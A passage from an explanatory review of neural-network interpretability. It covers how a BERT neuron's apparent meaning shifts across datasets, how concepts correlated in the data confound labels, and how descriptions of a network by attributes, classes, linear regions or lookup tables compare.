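In a later review, Smith wished the title had said that the hypothesis *is* wrong. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, how the feature understands that concept still needs explaining. Smith now sees sparse autoencoders as useful for exploration, but not for finding a model's true variables.

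### When the data change

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the data used to study it. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two samples of Wikipedia, and online novels. Each neuron was one of the 768 numbers in the model's final representation of a sentence.

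The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia samples, the top sentences were about events on particular dates, and in the novels, they described people taking out small objects. Each list on its own would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron.

Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. The figure was 82% for sets that most activated a random direction, so using directions instead of neurons made little difference to how often they found patterns. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

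Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by where the sentences lie in activation space. The four collections occupy largely separate areas, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one small neighbourhood, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. They distinguish *global* concepts, which become more common along a direction everywhere in the space, from *dataset-level* concepts, which do so only in the area that one collection occupies. *Local* concepts form clusters and have no direction.

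To look for global concepts, the study sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and counted the words in each group. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. This pattern held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once, so some global directions probably exist.

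A region-based label, such as "questions about songs, among sentences like these", would have been more accurate for neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues' local concepts are effectively region-based features. The narrower label is less likely to be wrong, but it doesn't describe inputs outside the region. Applying it to a new sentence also requires a rule for deciding whether the sentence belongs to the region, and the rule must allow for sentences that belong to no region. HDBSCAN allows for such sentences, but a mixture of factor analysers does not.

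More varied data do not help if two properties always occur together. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, all the honest replies in a data set are also formal, so a feature that separates them from the other replies could be labelled either "honesty" or "formality". Regions have this problem as much as neurons and directions do, and choosing between the labels requires examples that have one property without the other.

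### Several accurate descriptions

A description that passes these tests may not be the only accurate one. Suppose a network computes whether an odd number of its ten binary inputs are on, which extends XOR to more inputs. One description could use ten attributes, one for each input, and a rule for combining them. Another could sort the input combinations into 11 classes by how many inputs are on, and give the answer for each class. A third could be a lookup table with 1,024 rows. All three would give the right answer for every combination of binary inputs.

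The original XOR network has two attributes, three classes and four rows. Its neurons depend only on the sum of the inputs, so the classes match its internal workings better than the attributes do. Another network could give the same four answers by comparing the inputs separately, so correct answers alone do not show which description matches the computation.

A dictionary of directions can also become more like a lookup table as it grows. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes, where there are three colours and three shapes. Six directions are enough, but a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary might learn nine, one for each combination. With a large enough dictionary, it could learn one direction for every data point, which would reconstruct the data perfectly but explain nothing. Smith compares this to a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives every number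 its own name and cannot see why that is not a number system.

Describing a network by its linear regions is close to using a lookup table, because nearly every image falls in its own region. Grouping the regions makes the description more like one based on classes, but not one based on attributes, because groups of regions have no built-in way to combine.

Descriptions based on regions are therefore long unless the regions are combined into large groups. The exact tree for the forest data had more than seven million nodes, while ten averaged local maps per digit preserved most of Inception-v3's accuracy on MNIST. Descriptions based on attributes are even shorter when the attributes vary independently.

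A linear region offers a guarantee about the network's output on new inputs, whereas a lookup table is useless for them and a label based on examples may or may not hold. In region 101 of the XOR network, the output is s − 0.5 and s is at most 1, so none of the infinitely many inputs there can produce an output above 0.5. This does not guarantee that a human label fits every input in the region, and no such guarantee is available for networks with smooth activation functions.

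For causal control, regions have so far worked best when combined with directions, as in Finlayson and colleagues' steering test. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature may still steer a model after its mechanistic interpretation has failed, so a method can be useful for control without describing the network correctly.

If a model treats all the inputs in a class alike, a tester can check a few from each class instead of every input, as software testers already do. A stable region would be a natural class for a language model, but Janiak and colleagues sampled points only along lines and on flat slices, so the model could still treat inputs elsewhere in the same region differently.
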